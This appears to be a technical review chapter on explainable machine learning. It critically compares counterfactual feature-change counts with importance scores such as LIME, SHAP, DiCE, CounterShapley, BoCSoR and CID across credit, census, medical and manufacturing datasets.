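Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) made one of the earliest comparisons of feature-change counts with importance scores in *CERTIFAI*. They trained a neural network on the Pima diabetes data, which has eight features for each of 768 patients. They used a genetic search to generate counterfactuals for every patient and counted how often each feature changed. They plotted these counts beside the importance scores from XGBoost, a library that builds ensembles of decision trees. The two charts looked similar, with body mass index and glucose as the most important features.

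XGBoost's scores, however, describe its own trees, not the neural network. Body mass index and glucose help predict diabetes, so two accurate models would probably both use them. The charts could therefore look alike even if the count were a poor guide to which inputs the network relies on. Sharma and colleagues call the rankings "qualitatively similar" and give no correlation.

Limiting each feature to a permitted range could also have changed the count. Without limits, the search lowered one patient's body mass index from 35.3 to an impossible 10.1. With limits, it lowered her glucose from 115 to 71 instead. For a second patient, it raised the age from 34 to 44 without limits and lowered glucose from 168 to 89 with them. The paper does not state whether the count used limits.

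### Four methods on three datasets

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues compared the methods on the same models. They used census income and Lending Club loan data, with eight features each, and German credit data, with twenty. For 200 random test inputs from each dataset, they computed LIME and SHAP scores, ignoring the signs. They also measured how often each feature changed in counterfactuals from DiCE and from Wachter's method with random restarts, requesting between one and eight counterfactuals per input. They then averaged each feature's score over the inputs and computed the Pearson correlation between methods.

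All the methods agreed well on the Lending Club data, where the loan's grade was the dominant feature. Lending Club gives each loan one of seven grades based on the borrower's credit score and other information, so the grade summarises much of what predicts repayment. LIME ranked the grade first for 98 per cent of the test loans and SHAP for 73 per cent, and the counterfactual methods also gave it a high score.

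A dominant feature can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the methods disagree about all the other features. Suppose two methods both give the loan grade a score of 0.90, and give the other seven features scores of 0.02, 0.04, up to 0.14, but in opposite orders. The Pearson correlation is 0.96, while the Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is −0.33. Keshtmand and colleagues' loan rankings had a milder form of this problem, since most of their agreement with SHAP came from the top three features.

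On the census data, the counts agreed less with LIME and SHAP as the number of counterfactuals rose. LIME ranked weekly hours sixth of the eight features. With four counterfactuals per person, Wachter's method changed weekly hours almost as often as LIME's top three features. With the same number, DiCE changed weekly hours almost twice as often as sex, which LIME ranked fourth.

The German credit data produced the largest disagreement of the three datasets. DiCE's correlation with LIME and SHAP stayed below 0.25 regardless of how many counterfactuals the researchers requested, and could turn negative as they requested more. Of the twenty features, LIME ranked DiCE's top two, existing credits and dependants, only 13th and 18th. It ranked Wachter's top feature, the credit amount, 16th.

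Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the number of features explains this. A model with twenty features usually offers many ways to flip a prediction, and DiCE's reward for diversity pushes the later counterfactuals towards features that LIME and SHAP rank low. If DiCE changes those features more often than the highly ranked ones, the correlation becomes negative. Wachter's method, which has no such reward, correlated moderately with LIME and SHAP and agreed with them more than with DiCE.

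The exact weight on diversity mattered little, since DiCE's scores with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 had pairwise correlations above 0.96 on every dataset.

Two details of the set-up may have widened the gap. SHAP replaces features it has not yet revealed with background values, and the researchers used each feature's median. If an applicant's value equals the median, revealing it changes nothing, so SHAP gives the feature a score of zero. Most people in the German data have one existing credit and one dependant, which are the median values, so SHAP would give both features zero for most applicants, however much the model relied on them. Both features also have a median absolute deviation of zero, like capital gain in the census data, so the substitute scale may have meant that changing them added little to a counterfactual's distance. SHAP's background values cannot fully explain the gap,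 because LIME does not use them and also ranked both features low.

LIME's randomness is probably too small to explain a correlation below 0.25. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found an agreement of 0.944 between LIME's rankings from two runs with different random seeds. A count that agreed with LIME at that level would match it about as well as a second run of LIME does.

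Averages also hide disagreement between LIME and SHAP. Their average scores were strongly correlated on the census data, but their rankings for individuals differed systematically. LIME ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, and SHAP ranked race, occupation and type of employer higher. An auditor looking for discrimination could therefore start with a different feature depending on the method.

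### Whether the top-ranked features can flip a prediction

The researchers also used counterfactuals to test the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. For the necessity score, they let the generator change only the feature ranked first, second or third, and measured the share of requested counterfactuals it found. On the German data, changing any one of these features produced at most half of the requested counterfactuals, and often less than 30 per cent. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost all of them.

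That comparison is lopsided because it sets one feature against seventeen. Necessity also generally followed the LIME and SHAP rankings, so changing a higher-ranked feature alone was more likely to flip the prediction. The one exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on the census data, which was usually education. Changing the top three features together worked better than changing one, but when the researchers asked for more than one counterfactual, it still did not produce all of them.

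On the Lending Club data, changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce a single counterfactual. Its necessity score fell as the researchers requested more counterfactuals, and with DiCE the features outside the top three scored higher once the number exceeded four. Part of the fall occurs because a grade has only six alternative values, so its necessity score cannot exceed 0.75 if we request eight counterfactuals.

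To measure sufficiency, the researchers froze one highly ranked feature and let the others change. On the census and German data, the generators still found nearly all the requested counterfactuals, so the scores were close to zero. Even freezing the loan grade gave a score below 0.2 with DiCE. Wachter's method gave higher scores on the loan data, but mainly because its random restarts often failed to find several different counterfactuals.

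Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. But the sufficiency result is weak evidence against LIME and SHAP, because almost any ranking would do badly on this test when nineteen other features can change.

They also did not report necessity scores for DiCE's own leading features, so we do not know how often changing only the number of dependants would have flipped a German credit decision. If that change rarely flips the decision, the high count probably came from changes that accompanied more useful ones. If it often does, counting revealed something that LIME and SHAP missed.

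### A hospital model with 222 features

The last experiment in the same paper used a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Its inputs are 13 triage features describing the severity of the patient's condition, 9 demographic features, and 200 yes-or-no features for complaints such as chest pain. The researchers trained it on about 252,000 records, and its precision and recall were both 0.81. They compared DiCE, LIME and SHAP on 200 test patients.

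DiCE gave the most importance to triage features, LIME to the complaints, and SHAP to demographic features. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was almost zero. DiCE agreed more with LIME than with SHAP, and its correlation with SHAP disappeared when the researchers requested six or eight counterfactuals.

An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that the model relied mostly on medical complaints and treated demographic groups fairly. But DiCE's counterfactuals often changed demographic features, so those features may affect admissions. Neither result shows whether the model is fair. The researchers point out that demographic details can be valid medical signals.

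They also cite a smaller XGBoost model of the same admissions. Its developers selected features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. They kept 5 of the 9 demographic features, 6 of the 13 triage features and only 8 of the 200 complaints. This suggests demographic details help predict admission, but it does not show that the neural network relies on them.

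The median background probably explains some of SHAP's results here too. Most patients have few of the 200 complaints, so the median for a typical complaint is "absent", and SHAP gives a score of zero to every such complaint that a patient does not have. DiCE can still add that complaint to the record, which counts as a change. The researchers also gave tied features the lowest rank in the tie, which pushed the many complaints with zero scores further down SHAP's ranking.

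Fernández-Loría and colleagues found in another study that importance scores estimated from samples become less accurate as the number of features grows. DiCE found 99 per cent of the counterfactuals when the researchers requested one per patient, but 68 per cent when they requested eight, and only 53 of the 200 patients got all eight.

LIME's ranking also failed a direct check, in which changing only LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only its first or second. For about 26 per cent of patients, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, an urgency level assigned by the triage nurse. DiCE placed this index among its top ten features for more than 60 per cent of patients.

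The average rank of a group is a poor measure of how much a model uses demographic information, because a group of 200 complaints can have a low average rank even if it contains the most influential feature in the model. An auditor could instead let the generator change only the nine demographic features and report how many of the 200 predictions flip. They could then inspect those cases and ask a clinician whether the changes are medically relevant.

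### Comparisons since 2022

Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) found much closer agreement in *Don't Explain Noise*, but they measured the average size of each feature's changes rather than how often it changed. They compared this with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when we shuffle one feature's values among the records. The two measures gave very similar patterns across features on all their datasets. Some of the main differences came from limits on the counterfactuals, such as a rule that a person's age group could only increase.

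Forel and colleagues' comparison is cleaner than most because they explained random forests with integer programming, which finds the closest counterfactual exactly. Their results therefore did not depend on a random search stopping at a poor solution. The results still depended on the distance measure, in which they reduced the weight on changes to non-continuous features to a quarter. The similarity is also judged by eye from charts, and the sizes of feature changes may agree with permutation importance where counts would not. For example, a feature that changes slightly in every counterfactual has the highest possible count but a small average change.

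The agreement is also between averages, not individual explanations. When Forel and colleagues retrained a forest on the same data with a different random seed, the share of counterfactuals that still worked on the new forest ranged from 92 per cent on one dataset to 17 per cent on another. An average profile can therefore look sensible even when many individual counterfactuals depend on the random seed used to train the forest.

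Yuan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the features SHAP ranked highest were mostly not the ones their four counterfactual generators changed. Their SHAP comparison used an XGBoost model and two people from each dataset, one close to the average and one far from it. For both people in the census data, weekly hours contributed most towards a high-income prediction and education contributed most against it, but most counterfactuals changed capital gain instead.

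That describes the 41-year-old man near the average fairly well, but not the other person, a 36-year-old man who worked 70 hours a week. Of the 20 counterfactuals printed for him, 15 changed weekly hours, 9 changed education and 7 changed capital gain. By this count, SHAP's two leading features rank above capital gain.

In the German credit data, SHAP scored loan purpose as a large influence on one applicant's prediction. The researchers had frozen that feature, so its change frequency had to be zero. Any comparison between counts and importance scores should leave out frozen features, or unfreeze them for the test.

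A more recent method combines the two approaches. In *GradCFA*, Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2026) record how sensitive the model's output is to each feature at every step of a gradient search for counterfactuals. They average these gradients over the search and use the size of the result as the feature's score. On three datasets, covering credit approval, obesity and fetal health, the top feature was the same as SHAP's, but the lower ranks varied more.

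In at least two of these datasets, it is easy for the methods to agree on the top-ranked feature. Obesity levels are based on body mass index, so weight almost determines them. In the fetal-health data, the leading features are categories describing the pattern of the heart-rate trace, so they are similar to the loan grade in the Lending Club data.

Sanderson and colleagues then checked their scores by freezing one feature at a time. In the credit data, the model gave the counterfactuals an average probability of 0.78 for the wanted class when every feature could change. Freezing prior default, the top-ranked feature, reduced this to 0.37, and the search failed. Freezing income, the second-ranked feature, reduced it to 0.54, while freezing debt, the lowest-ranked, left it at 0.77. This check is more informative than a correlation with SHAP because it tests how well the search works when each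 feature can't change.

A raw count could have given a different answer in their example of an obese person. All five counterfactuals changed the person's weight, height and physical activity level, so each of these features has a change frequency of 1.0. Yet physical activity had one of the lowest GradCFA scores, and freezing it hardly affected the search. The search seems to have changed physical activity every time without needing to.

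### What agreement can prove

LIME, SHAP and change frequencies can disagree even when each is computed perfectly, because they measure different things. Conti and colleagues also note that importance methods can rank features differently for the same model and data. On the hospital data, LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated, so no set of change frequencies could have agreed closely with both. Treating either one as correct would have decided the comparison in advance.

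There is also a mathematical reason not to treat SHAP as a standard for counterfactuals. SHAP's exact scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. They are also linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of those models' scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that for any method with both properties, infinitely many pairs of models receive the same scores but respond differently when the input changes. Without further assumptions, someone who uses only the scores to predict these responses cannot generally do better than guessing.

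The theorem does not establish how often trained models cause this problem in practice. A bank's model may well be simple enough for its SHAP scores and counterfactuals to identify the same features, but we cannot assume that they will also agree for another model.

Agreement is most useful when the methods have different weaknesses. If LIME, SHAP and two dissimilar generators all rank loan grade first, a quirk of one distance measure is unlikely to be the reason. Agreement is less convincing when two methods share a setting, such as feature scaling. Even when every method ranks the same feature first, that is little evidence about the order of the others, so a published comparison should include the rank correlation with the top feature removed.

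When change frequency and an importance score disagree, an analyst can test the model directly. Suppose a feature has a high change frequency but a SHAP score near zero. The analyst can change that feature in many inputs, first alone and then together with one or two others, and record how often the prediction flips with the change but not without it. If this never happens, the generator probably changed the feature unnecessarily. If it happens often, the SHAP score may be low because of the background values, or because the feature matters to the decision but contributes little on average.

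### Models with a known answer

Another way to evaluate a count is to use a model whose workings we already know. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues did this for the small classifier that returns yes when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, with both features equal to 1. In their test data, each feature takes values evenly spread between 0 and 1. The first four rows below are exact answers to different questions about this model, and the remaining rows are the scores the researchers obtained:

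| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the total when the feature drops by 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0010 |
| Share of the feature's values that flip the answer alone | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Share of the minimal change sets | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value for the yes-or-no answer | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, median as background | 1.00 | 0.00 |
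| DiCE change frequency | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Wachter change frequency | 1.000 | 0.975 |

SHAP comes very close to the exact Shapley values when it uses the training data as background. With the median as background, it gives x₂ no credit, although changing x₂ alone can flip the answer. x₂ gets no credit because its median happens to be 0.5, so when x₁ is 1, the total is exactly 0.5, just enough for a yes. If the median of x₂ were 0.49, the answer would be no, and SHAP would give each feature 0.5.

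The two features look equally important by change frequency, which fits the fact that either can flip the answer. But the frequencies add up to more than 1.9, so nearly every counterfactual changed both features when changing one would have been enough. A search that changes every feature gives each a frequency near 1, whatever the model does. The counts therefore match the equal shares in the third row only in ranking, and that match comes from the search rather than the model.

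Each row of exact answers is correct for its own question, so the model's formula alone does not determine which answer is right. A test designer has to decide whether importance concerns the score or the final decision, whether features change alone or together, which new values are allowed, and whether the test concerns the model or the process that produced the data. If a model ignores a real cause of loan defaults, for example, an explanation that leaves out that cause is right about the model.

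In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) measure importance by what affects the model, even if it has learned the wrong relationship. For tabular data, they train a neural network on three features that each take evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The correct label depends on whether a weighted sum of sine functions of the features, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, exceeds 0.6. They define a feature's true importance for an input as the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step (0.01).

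They scored each method by how much its distribution of importance overlapped with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Similarity to the defined answer |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 |
| LORE | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

The gradient's success follows almost directly from the definition, because both measure how the output responds to a very small change in a feature. SHAP compares the input with a baseline much further away, so its lower score does not mean that it calculated Shapley values badly. LORE, which came second, fits a decision tree to artificial inputs near the original and can produce counterfactual rules from it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not test change frequencies, which their definition would suit poorly because a step of 0.01 seldom flips a decision.

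Other tests define the right answer more simply. *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, a 2021 paper by Riccardo Guidotti, used classifiers with known rules instead of trained models. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* recounts that in those tests, importance methods missed relevant features and gave others the wrong weight, while rule-based methods missed more conditions as the number of features grew. It adds that there are still too few datasets with carefully prepared expected explanations. *Local MDI+* (2025) used simulated data to measure how close counterfactuals stayed to the original on features that carry information about the class, but it did not count how often each feature changed.

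The features a model ignores are the easiest to identify, and a reliable count should give them a frequency near zero. DiCE's random search failed this test for age and weekly hours in the introductory tutorial. An analyst can find such an error without comparing the counts with SHAP.

For features that the model does use, a small artificial model allows an exact test. Three features with 101 possible values each give about a million inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all. A researcher could weight each counterfactual, for example by giving less weight to more distant ones, and compute the exact frequency with which each feature changes. Comparing these frequencies with DiCE's or CERTIFAI's counts would show each generator's error relative to the chosen weights. Repeating the test with correlated features and ignored columns would show which conditions increase the error.

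## Measures that also use the size and effect of a change

A change frequency counts every change equally, and a threshold excludes the smallest changes but still counts the rest equally. Several other scores use more information about each change, such as its size, its effect on the model's output, or whether the prediction would have flipped without it.

### Average change size

The simplest alternative is to average the sizes of a feature's changes instead of counting them. With k counterfactuals for an input x, the score of feature j is

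sⱼ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ |cᵢⱼ − xⱼ| / range(Xⱼ)

Forel and colleagues compared average absolute changes with permutation importance. They also found that on the two datasets where a few features had most of the importance, counterfactuals were the most likely to keep working after retraining. Counterfactuals failed more often where many features mattered.

A single large change can dominate the average. For the 41-year-old man in the census data, capital gain changes by an average of 18 per cent of its range and age by 5.5 per cent, but one of the five counterfactuals accounts for 96 per cent of the capital gain figure. If we use the median instead, capital gain drops to 0.9 per cent, while age stays at 5.5 per cent. Categorical features are also a problem because a change of category has no size. If each one counts as 1, the man's relationship status scores 0.8, more than four times the 0.18 for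 average capital gain.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. In the earlier example, the applicant was 8 points short and needed either £8,000 more income or four more years in the job. Both changes raise the score equally, but the income change covers 4 per cent of its feature's range and the job change covers 10 per cent. A feature to which the model is very sensitive needs only a small change, so its average change can be small because the feature is influential.

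*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) instead uses change sizes to steer the generator. Its method aggregates the relative change in each feature across an applicant's nearest neighbours and uses the results as weights. Counts of feature changes in the generated counterfactuals will partly reproduce these weights, so they are not independent evidence of which features the model relies on.

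### Dividing the change in the score

*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) directly measures how feature changes affect the model's score. Its Counterfactual Feature Importance (CFI) methods take an input x, one finished counterfactual c and the model's score M, and divide the difference M(c) − M(x) among the features that changed.

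The greedy version starts from x and makes whichever change raises the score most. It then makes the best remaining change, and continues until it reaches c. Each feature's value is the rise in the score at its own step, so it depends on which changes came before. CounterShapley removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. If K features changed and δ is the set of them, the value of feature i is

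φᵢ = Σ [|V|! (K − |V| − 1)! / K!] × [M(V ∪ {i}) − M(V)], summed over all V ⊆ δ without i

where M(V) is the score after making only the changes in V. This is a Shapley value, like the one for the applicant who lacked four items, but here the players are the changes in a single counterfactual. SHAP starts from the average prediction, while CounterShapley starts from the prediction for x.

In one of the paper's examples, a model refuses a credit card to a 20-year-old who earns $1,200. It would approve a 28-year-old who earns $4,000, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.95 and past the threshold of 0.5. CounterShapley attributes 53.3 per cent of the rise to salary and 46.7 per cent to age. Many models could produce these percentages. Here are two, with different scores for making only one of the changes:

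| | Lender 1: both changes needed | Lender 2: either change enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the new salary only | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Score with the new age only | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Greedy value, salary | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Greedy value, age | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| CounterShapley value, salary | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| CounterShapley value, age | 0.35 | 0.35 |

For Lender 1, salary adds 0.15 if it changes first and 0.65 if it changes second, so its CounterShapley value is (0.15 + 0.65)/2 = 0.40. For Lender 2, salary adds 0.40 in either order, so its value is also 0.40. With two features, the CounterShapley values depend only on the total rise and on the gap between the two single-change scores, which is 0.05 for both lenders. The values therefore cannot show whether the applicant needs both changes or just one.

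The greedy values differ between the lenders but are easy to misread. For Lender 1, age looks four times as important as salary only because it was changed second. In another of the paper's examples, with four changes, salary produces the biggest step on the greedy path but gets only 23.2 per cent of the CounterShapley total. Sex gets 40.6 per cent, although its own step is small, because changing it first makes the later changes more effective.

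The two methods agree if the changes do not interact. In a logistic regression, the changes do not interact in their effect on the log-odds, but they do in their effect on the probability, because the same rise in the log-odds moves the probability more near 50 per cent than near 0 or 100. An analyst therefore has to choose a scale before dividing the score.

Averaging over orders can also hide a decisive feature, because positive and negative effects cancel. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a score for three features that each equal 1 or 0:

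A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

The score is 1 when A₁, A₂ and A₃ are all present, and removing any one of them lowers it to 0. If a generator returns a counterfactual that removes all three, CounterShapley assigns half the change to A₁, half to A₂ and none to A₃, although removing A₃ alone would have been enough.

A value can be negative for a change that the counterfactual needs. Meulemeester and colleagues found such a case with a random forest that rates wine. One change lowered the score when made alone and in some combinations, but without it the other changes did not flip the prediction. For such cases they recommend a third chart, the Constellation chart, which plots the score for every combination of changes. This chart would distinguish the two lenders. It also showed that the change of occupation was unnecessary in a counterfactual that DiCE produced from the census data.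 The CounterShapley value alone would still be positive for an unnecessary change that raised the score.

Unlike a plain count, CFI gives a value of zero to any change that has no effect on the model's output. In the paper's test on a small decision tree that used three of five features, CounterShapley gave non-zero values only to those three, in 44, 20 and 44 per cent of explanations, while LIME gave non-zero scores to all five. This was an easy test for CounterShapley, since the counterfactuals came from NICE, which had probably removed most useless changes. In a second test, a random forest was trained on three informative features and three random ones. The informative features had non-zero values in 84, 36 and 31 per cent of explanations, against 3 to 7 per cent for the random ones. Those small percentages may be correct, because the forest had fitted some of the noise.

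If a counterfactual changes only one feature, CFI assigns that feature the whole difference in the score. CFI is therefore most useful with generators that change several features at once. It assigns no value to unchanged features, so ranking all the model's inputs requires counterfactuals for many people and a rule for averaging the resulting values.

### Undoing one change at a time

Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues (2023), in *From local counterfactuals to global feature importance*, proposed a score that depends on the decision rather than the size of the output. They call it the Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio, or BoCSoR. It needs a trained model, a dataset, an original class O and a target class C, and it has four steps:

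1. For every input in O, find the distance to its nearest neighbour in C. Keep the inputs for which this distance is below a chosen percentile. These are the boundary inputs, B.
2. For each boundary input b, find its k nearest neighbours in C and place evenly spaced points on the straight line to each one.
3. Among the points that the model assigns to C, take the one closest to b as the counterfactual c_b.
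4. Set one feature of c_b back to its value in b. If the model returns O again, the feature is relevant for b. Repeat for every feature.

The score counts the boundary inputs for which the feature is relevant:

BoCSoRⱼ = |{b ∈ B : f(c_b with feature j set back to bⱼ) = O}|

Dividing this by the number of boundary inputs gives a frequency. The fourth step is essential because a point on the line between two people differs from the first person on every feature where the two differ, so an ordinary count would give nearly every numerical feature a frequency close to 1.

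The paper describes BoCSoR as how often changing a feature in isolation crosses the boundary. That is true only when starting from the counterfactual. The test undoes one change, keeps the others, and checks whether the original prediction returns, whereas the necessity score measures whether a change would have flipped the original prediction by itself. For Lender 1, undoing either change brings back the refusal, so salary and age are both relevant, even though neither change is enough alone. Lender 2 would approve the loan after either change, so undoing just one leaves the approval intact and neither feature counts as relevant.

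BoCSoR's own search usually stops closer to the boundary than that, and how close depends on the number of points on each line. Suppose an applicant is 10 points below the threshold and her nearest accepted neighbour is 10 points above it. Income accounts for 12 of the 20 points between them, years in the job for 6 and age for 2. With two points on the line, the search returns the one two-thirds of the way along, 3.3 points above the threshold. Undoing the income change lowers the score by 8 points and undoing the job change lowers it by 4, so both features are relevant. Undoing the age change lowers it by only 1.3, so age is not relevant. With ten points on the line, the search stops 0.9 points above the threshold. Undoing the age change now lowers the score by 1.1 points, so all three features are relevant. The finer search finds a closer counterfactual but no longer distinguishes the major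 change in income from the minor change in age.

With too few points per line, the search fails to find a counterfactual for many inputs. Alfeo and colleagues tested BoCSoR on brain scans of people doing an emotional task and a social task. With two points per line, the search found a counterfactual for only 53 and 39 per cent of boundary inputs, respectively. They chose ten points, which raised this to 88 and 86 per cent, although twenty raised it to 94 and 95 per cent.

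The scans also show the method's main practical advantage, which is speed. Each record had 30,135 features, one for every pair of brain regions. BoCSoR took about three minutes per task, while SHAP's general-purpose version took about 43 minutes on the same number of inputs. In separate tests with artificial data, the researchers duplicated some informative features, and BoCSoR gave the copies higher scores than SHAP did. They interpret this as robustness to correlation. But SHAP divides credit between features that carry the same information, which may accurately describe a model that uses both copies.

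BoCSoR also depends on which class we start from. In *BoXoR-C*, Maratea and Lugubre applied the relevance test to clusters of similar inputs in both directions. With a census model of income, education was the leading feature in counterfactuals that moved people from above $50,000 a year to below it, and capital gain was the leading feature in the other direction. The model was a logistic regression, whose weights are the same in both directions, so the difference came from the people near the boundary and their neighbours. A ranking from refused applicants may therefore not apply to accepted ones.

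### Tests against experts' expectations

In *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi compared BoCSoR's rankings with experts' judgement. The data came from Koerber Tissue, which makes tissue-paper machines. A neural network used more than 650 test records to classify the finished paper's bulk and resistance as low, medium or high. Production experts and data analysts agreed on whether each feature's importance was low, medium or high. They rated three features high for both bulk and resistance: the type of product, the number of layers, and whether the raw paper was structured.

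To score a ranking, the researchers labelled its top three features "high", the next six "medium" and the rest "low", matching the number of features at each level in the experts' lists. They then computed the share of correct labels. BoCSoR was more accurate than SHAP for two of the three bulk classes and all three resistance classes, and SHAP was more accurate for the remaining bulk class. A random ranking would get about 36 per cent of the labels right for bulk and 38 per cent for resistance.

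*Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure* (Alfeo and Cimino) adapts BoCSoR to models that predict a number and compares it directly with DiCE's importance scores. The adapted version looks for pairs of records with similar inputs but very different outputs. It copies one feature value from the second record into the first, and counts the feature if the new prediction is closer to the second record's prediction than to the first's original one. This test starts from the original input, so it is closer to the necessity score than BoCSoR is.

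They used a decision tree to predict the bulk of the paper from ten features, three of which the experts considered important. The results, from ten repetitions with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were:

| | Regression version of BoCSoR | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the tree's own importance scores | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.23 ± 0.18 |
| Share of features at the experts' level | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.58 ± 0.08 |
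| Running time in seconds | 21.0 ± 0.9 | 39.1 ± 0.8 |

The expert test is less impressive than it looks. With three important features out of ten, a random ranking would on average place 58 per cent of the ten correctly, the same as DiCE. The new method's score of 0.66 means that its top three contained on average 1.3 of the experts' three features, against 0.9 for DiCE. The rank correlation is better evidence, because it compares the rankings with the model instead of with expectations about paper. But Alfeo and Cimino chose their method's two settings by trying values between 3 and 20 and looking for a good trade-off among the measures they report, which gives it an advantage over a method without such tuning. On artificial data with five informative features out of fifteen, the rank correlations were much closer, at 0.79 and 0.72.

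Experts can judge which features *should* predict bulk, but an accurate model may use others that carry the same information. A mismatch may therefore reflect a fault in the model rather than in the explanation. A method that always agrees with the experts would be of little use for finding such faults.

### Comparing successes with failures

A plain count uses only the attempts that flipped the prediction. If a generator changes a useless feature in half of all its attempts, the feature will also change in about half of the successful ones. Comparing these with the failed attempts would show that the feature is useless, because it changes just as often in both.

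CID, the method of Conti and colleagues, uses this comparison. For each input it collects 50 counterfactuals and 50 altered inputs that failed to flip the prediction. It then estimates two smooth curves for every numerical feature, p for the values in the successful set and q for those in the failed set. It does this by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each value and adds the bumps together. The overlap of the two curves is

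o(p, q) = ∫ min(p, q) dx / ∫ max(p, q) dx

and the feature's importance is d₁ = 1 − o(p, q). The score is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they have no region in common.

In the paper's numerical example, the curve p has a height of 1/2 between 0 and 2. The curve q has a height of 19/40 between 0 and 2 and of 1/60 between 2 and 5. The area under whichever curve is lower at each point is 2 × 19/40 = 0.95. The area under whichever is higher is 1 between 0 and 2, plus 3 × 1/60 = 0.05 between 2 and 5, or 1.05 in total. The overlap is therefore 0.95/1.05 = 19/21, and d₁ is 2/21, or about 0.095. The score is low because only 0.05 of q's area lies beyond 2, even though q extends much further than p.

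Conti and colleagues prove that d₁ is a true distance (it satisfies the triangle inequality, for example), so it compares curves consistently. The proof does not show that the distance between these particular curves measures what the model relies on. The exact formula also matters little for ranking features. Both curves have an area of 1, so the two integrals always add up to 2, and d₁ gives the same order as the smaller area alone.

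CID examines one feature at a time and, in the published experiments, assumes that features are independent. DiCE's random search draws new values for each feature separately, so the altered inputs do not reflect the correlations in real data. Conti and colleagues point out that the curves would reflect these correlations if the generator preserved them. Even then, separate curves can miss interactions between features. Suppose a model approves people only if two measurements are both high or both low, and the generator makes each one high half the time. Each measurement is then high in half of the successes and half of the failures, so CID would score both near zero even though they are the only features the model uses. CID also works poorly for categorical features, because a smooth curve does not describe a feature with two or three values well.

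In the 100 repeated runs for one diabetes patient and one heart patient, CID's scores varied more than DiCE's change frequencies. CID's rankings also had little in common with those of the other methods. On the Diabetes data, which have eight features, CID's top four features overlapped with DiCE's by 46 per cent, with SHAP's by 57 per cent and with LIME's by 53 per cent. Two random selections of four would overlap by 50 per cent on average. The overlap between pairs of the other three methods was 67 to 84 per cent. CID may measure something that the other three do not, or its ranking may be mostly noise.

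### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Conti and colleagues tried to settle this with two tests of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model's actual behaviour. Let f be the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. Comprehensiveness removes the features in order of importance and averages the fall in that probability:

(1/(d + 1)) Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top l features)], for l = 0 to d

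A higher value is better, because removing important features should lower the probability. Sufficiency uses the same formula but keeps only the top l features, so a lower value is better. It is unrelated to the sufficiency score of Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues. The researchers removed a feature by replacing its value with the feature's mean.

They used a logistic regression for the Diabetes data and a random forest for the Heart data. The intervals are two standard errors either side of the mean:

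| | Comprehensiveness, Diabetes | Comprehensiveness, Heart | Sufficiency, Diabetes | Sufficiency, Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CID | 0.54 ± 0.26 | 1.80 ± 0.10 | −0.13 ± 0.14 | 2.21 ± 0.14 |
| DiCE change frequency | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 1.24 ± 0.08 | 0.39 ± 0.28 | 2.72 ± 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 1.37 ± 0.07 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 2.70 ± 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.13 ± 0.13 | 1.82 ± 0.08 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 2.27 ± 0.13 |

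CID does better than the change frequency in every column. On the Diabetes data it also beats SHAP and LIME, although its interval for comprehensiveness barely avoids overlapping SHAP's. On the Heart data it ties with LIME. The Heart figures cannot be the averages that the formula defines, because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. They may be sums that the researchers did not divide by d + 1, which would not change the order of the methods within a dataset.

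Conti and colleagues varied CID's settings in the paper's appendix, and the results raise a more serious doubt. The results above use a bell-shaped (Gaussian) bump for the curves. With either of two other shapes, comprehensiveness on the Diabetes data fell from 0.54 to 0.16 (± 0.03). With DiCE's genetic search instead of its random search, it fell to 0.12. These values are close to the 0.13 of SHAP and LIME, so most of CID's lead on this measure depends on using the Gaussian bump and the random search.

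The rankings changed just as much. The top four features with the Gaussian shape shared only 24 and 27 per cent of their members with the top four from the other two shapes, about half the overlap expected by chance. The shape of the bump should be a technical detail, and a score that depends so heavily on it is hard to interpret as a property of the model. Conti and colleagues recommend the Gaussian setting because it did best on comprehensiveness, but a fair test of that choice would need data that wasn't used to make it.

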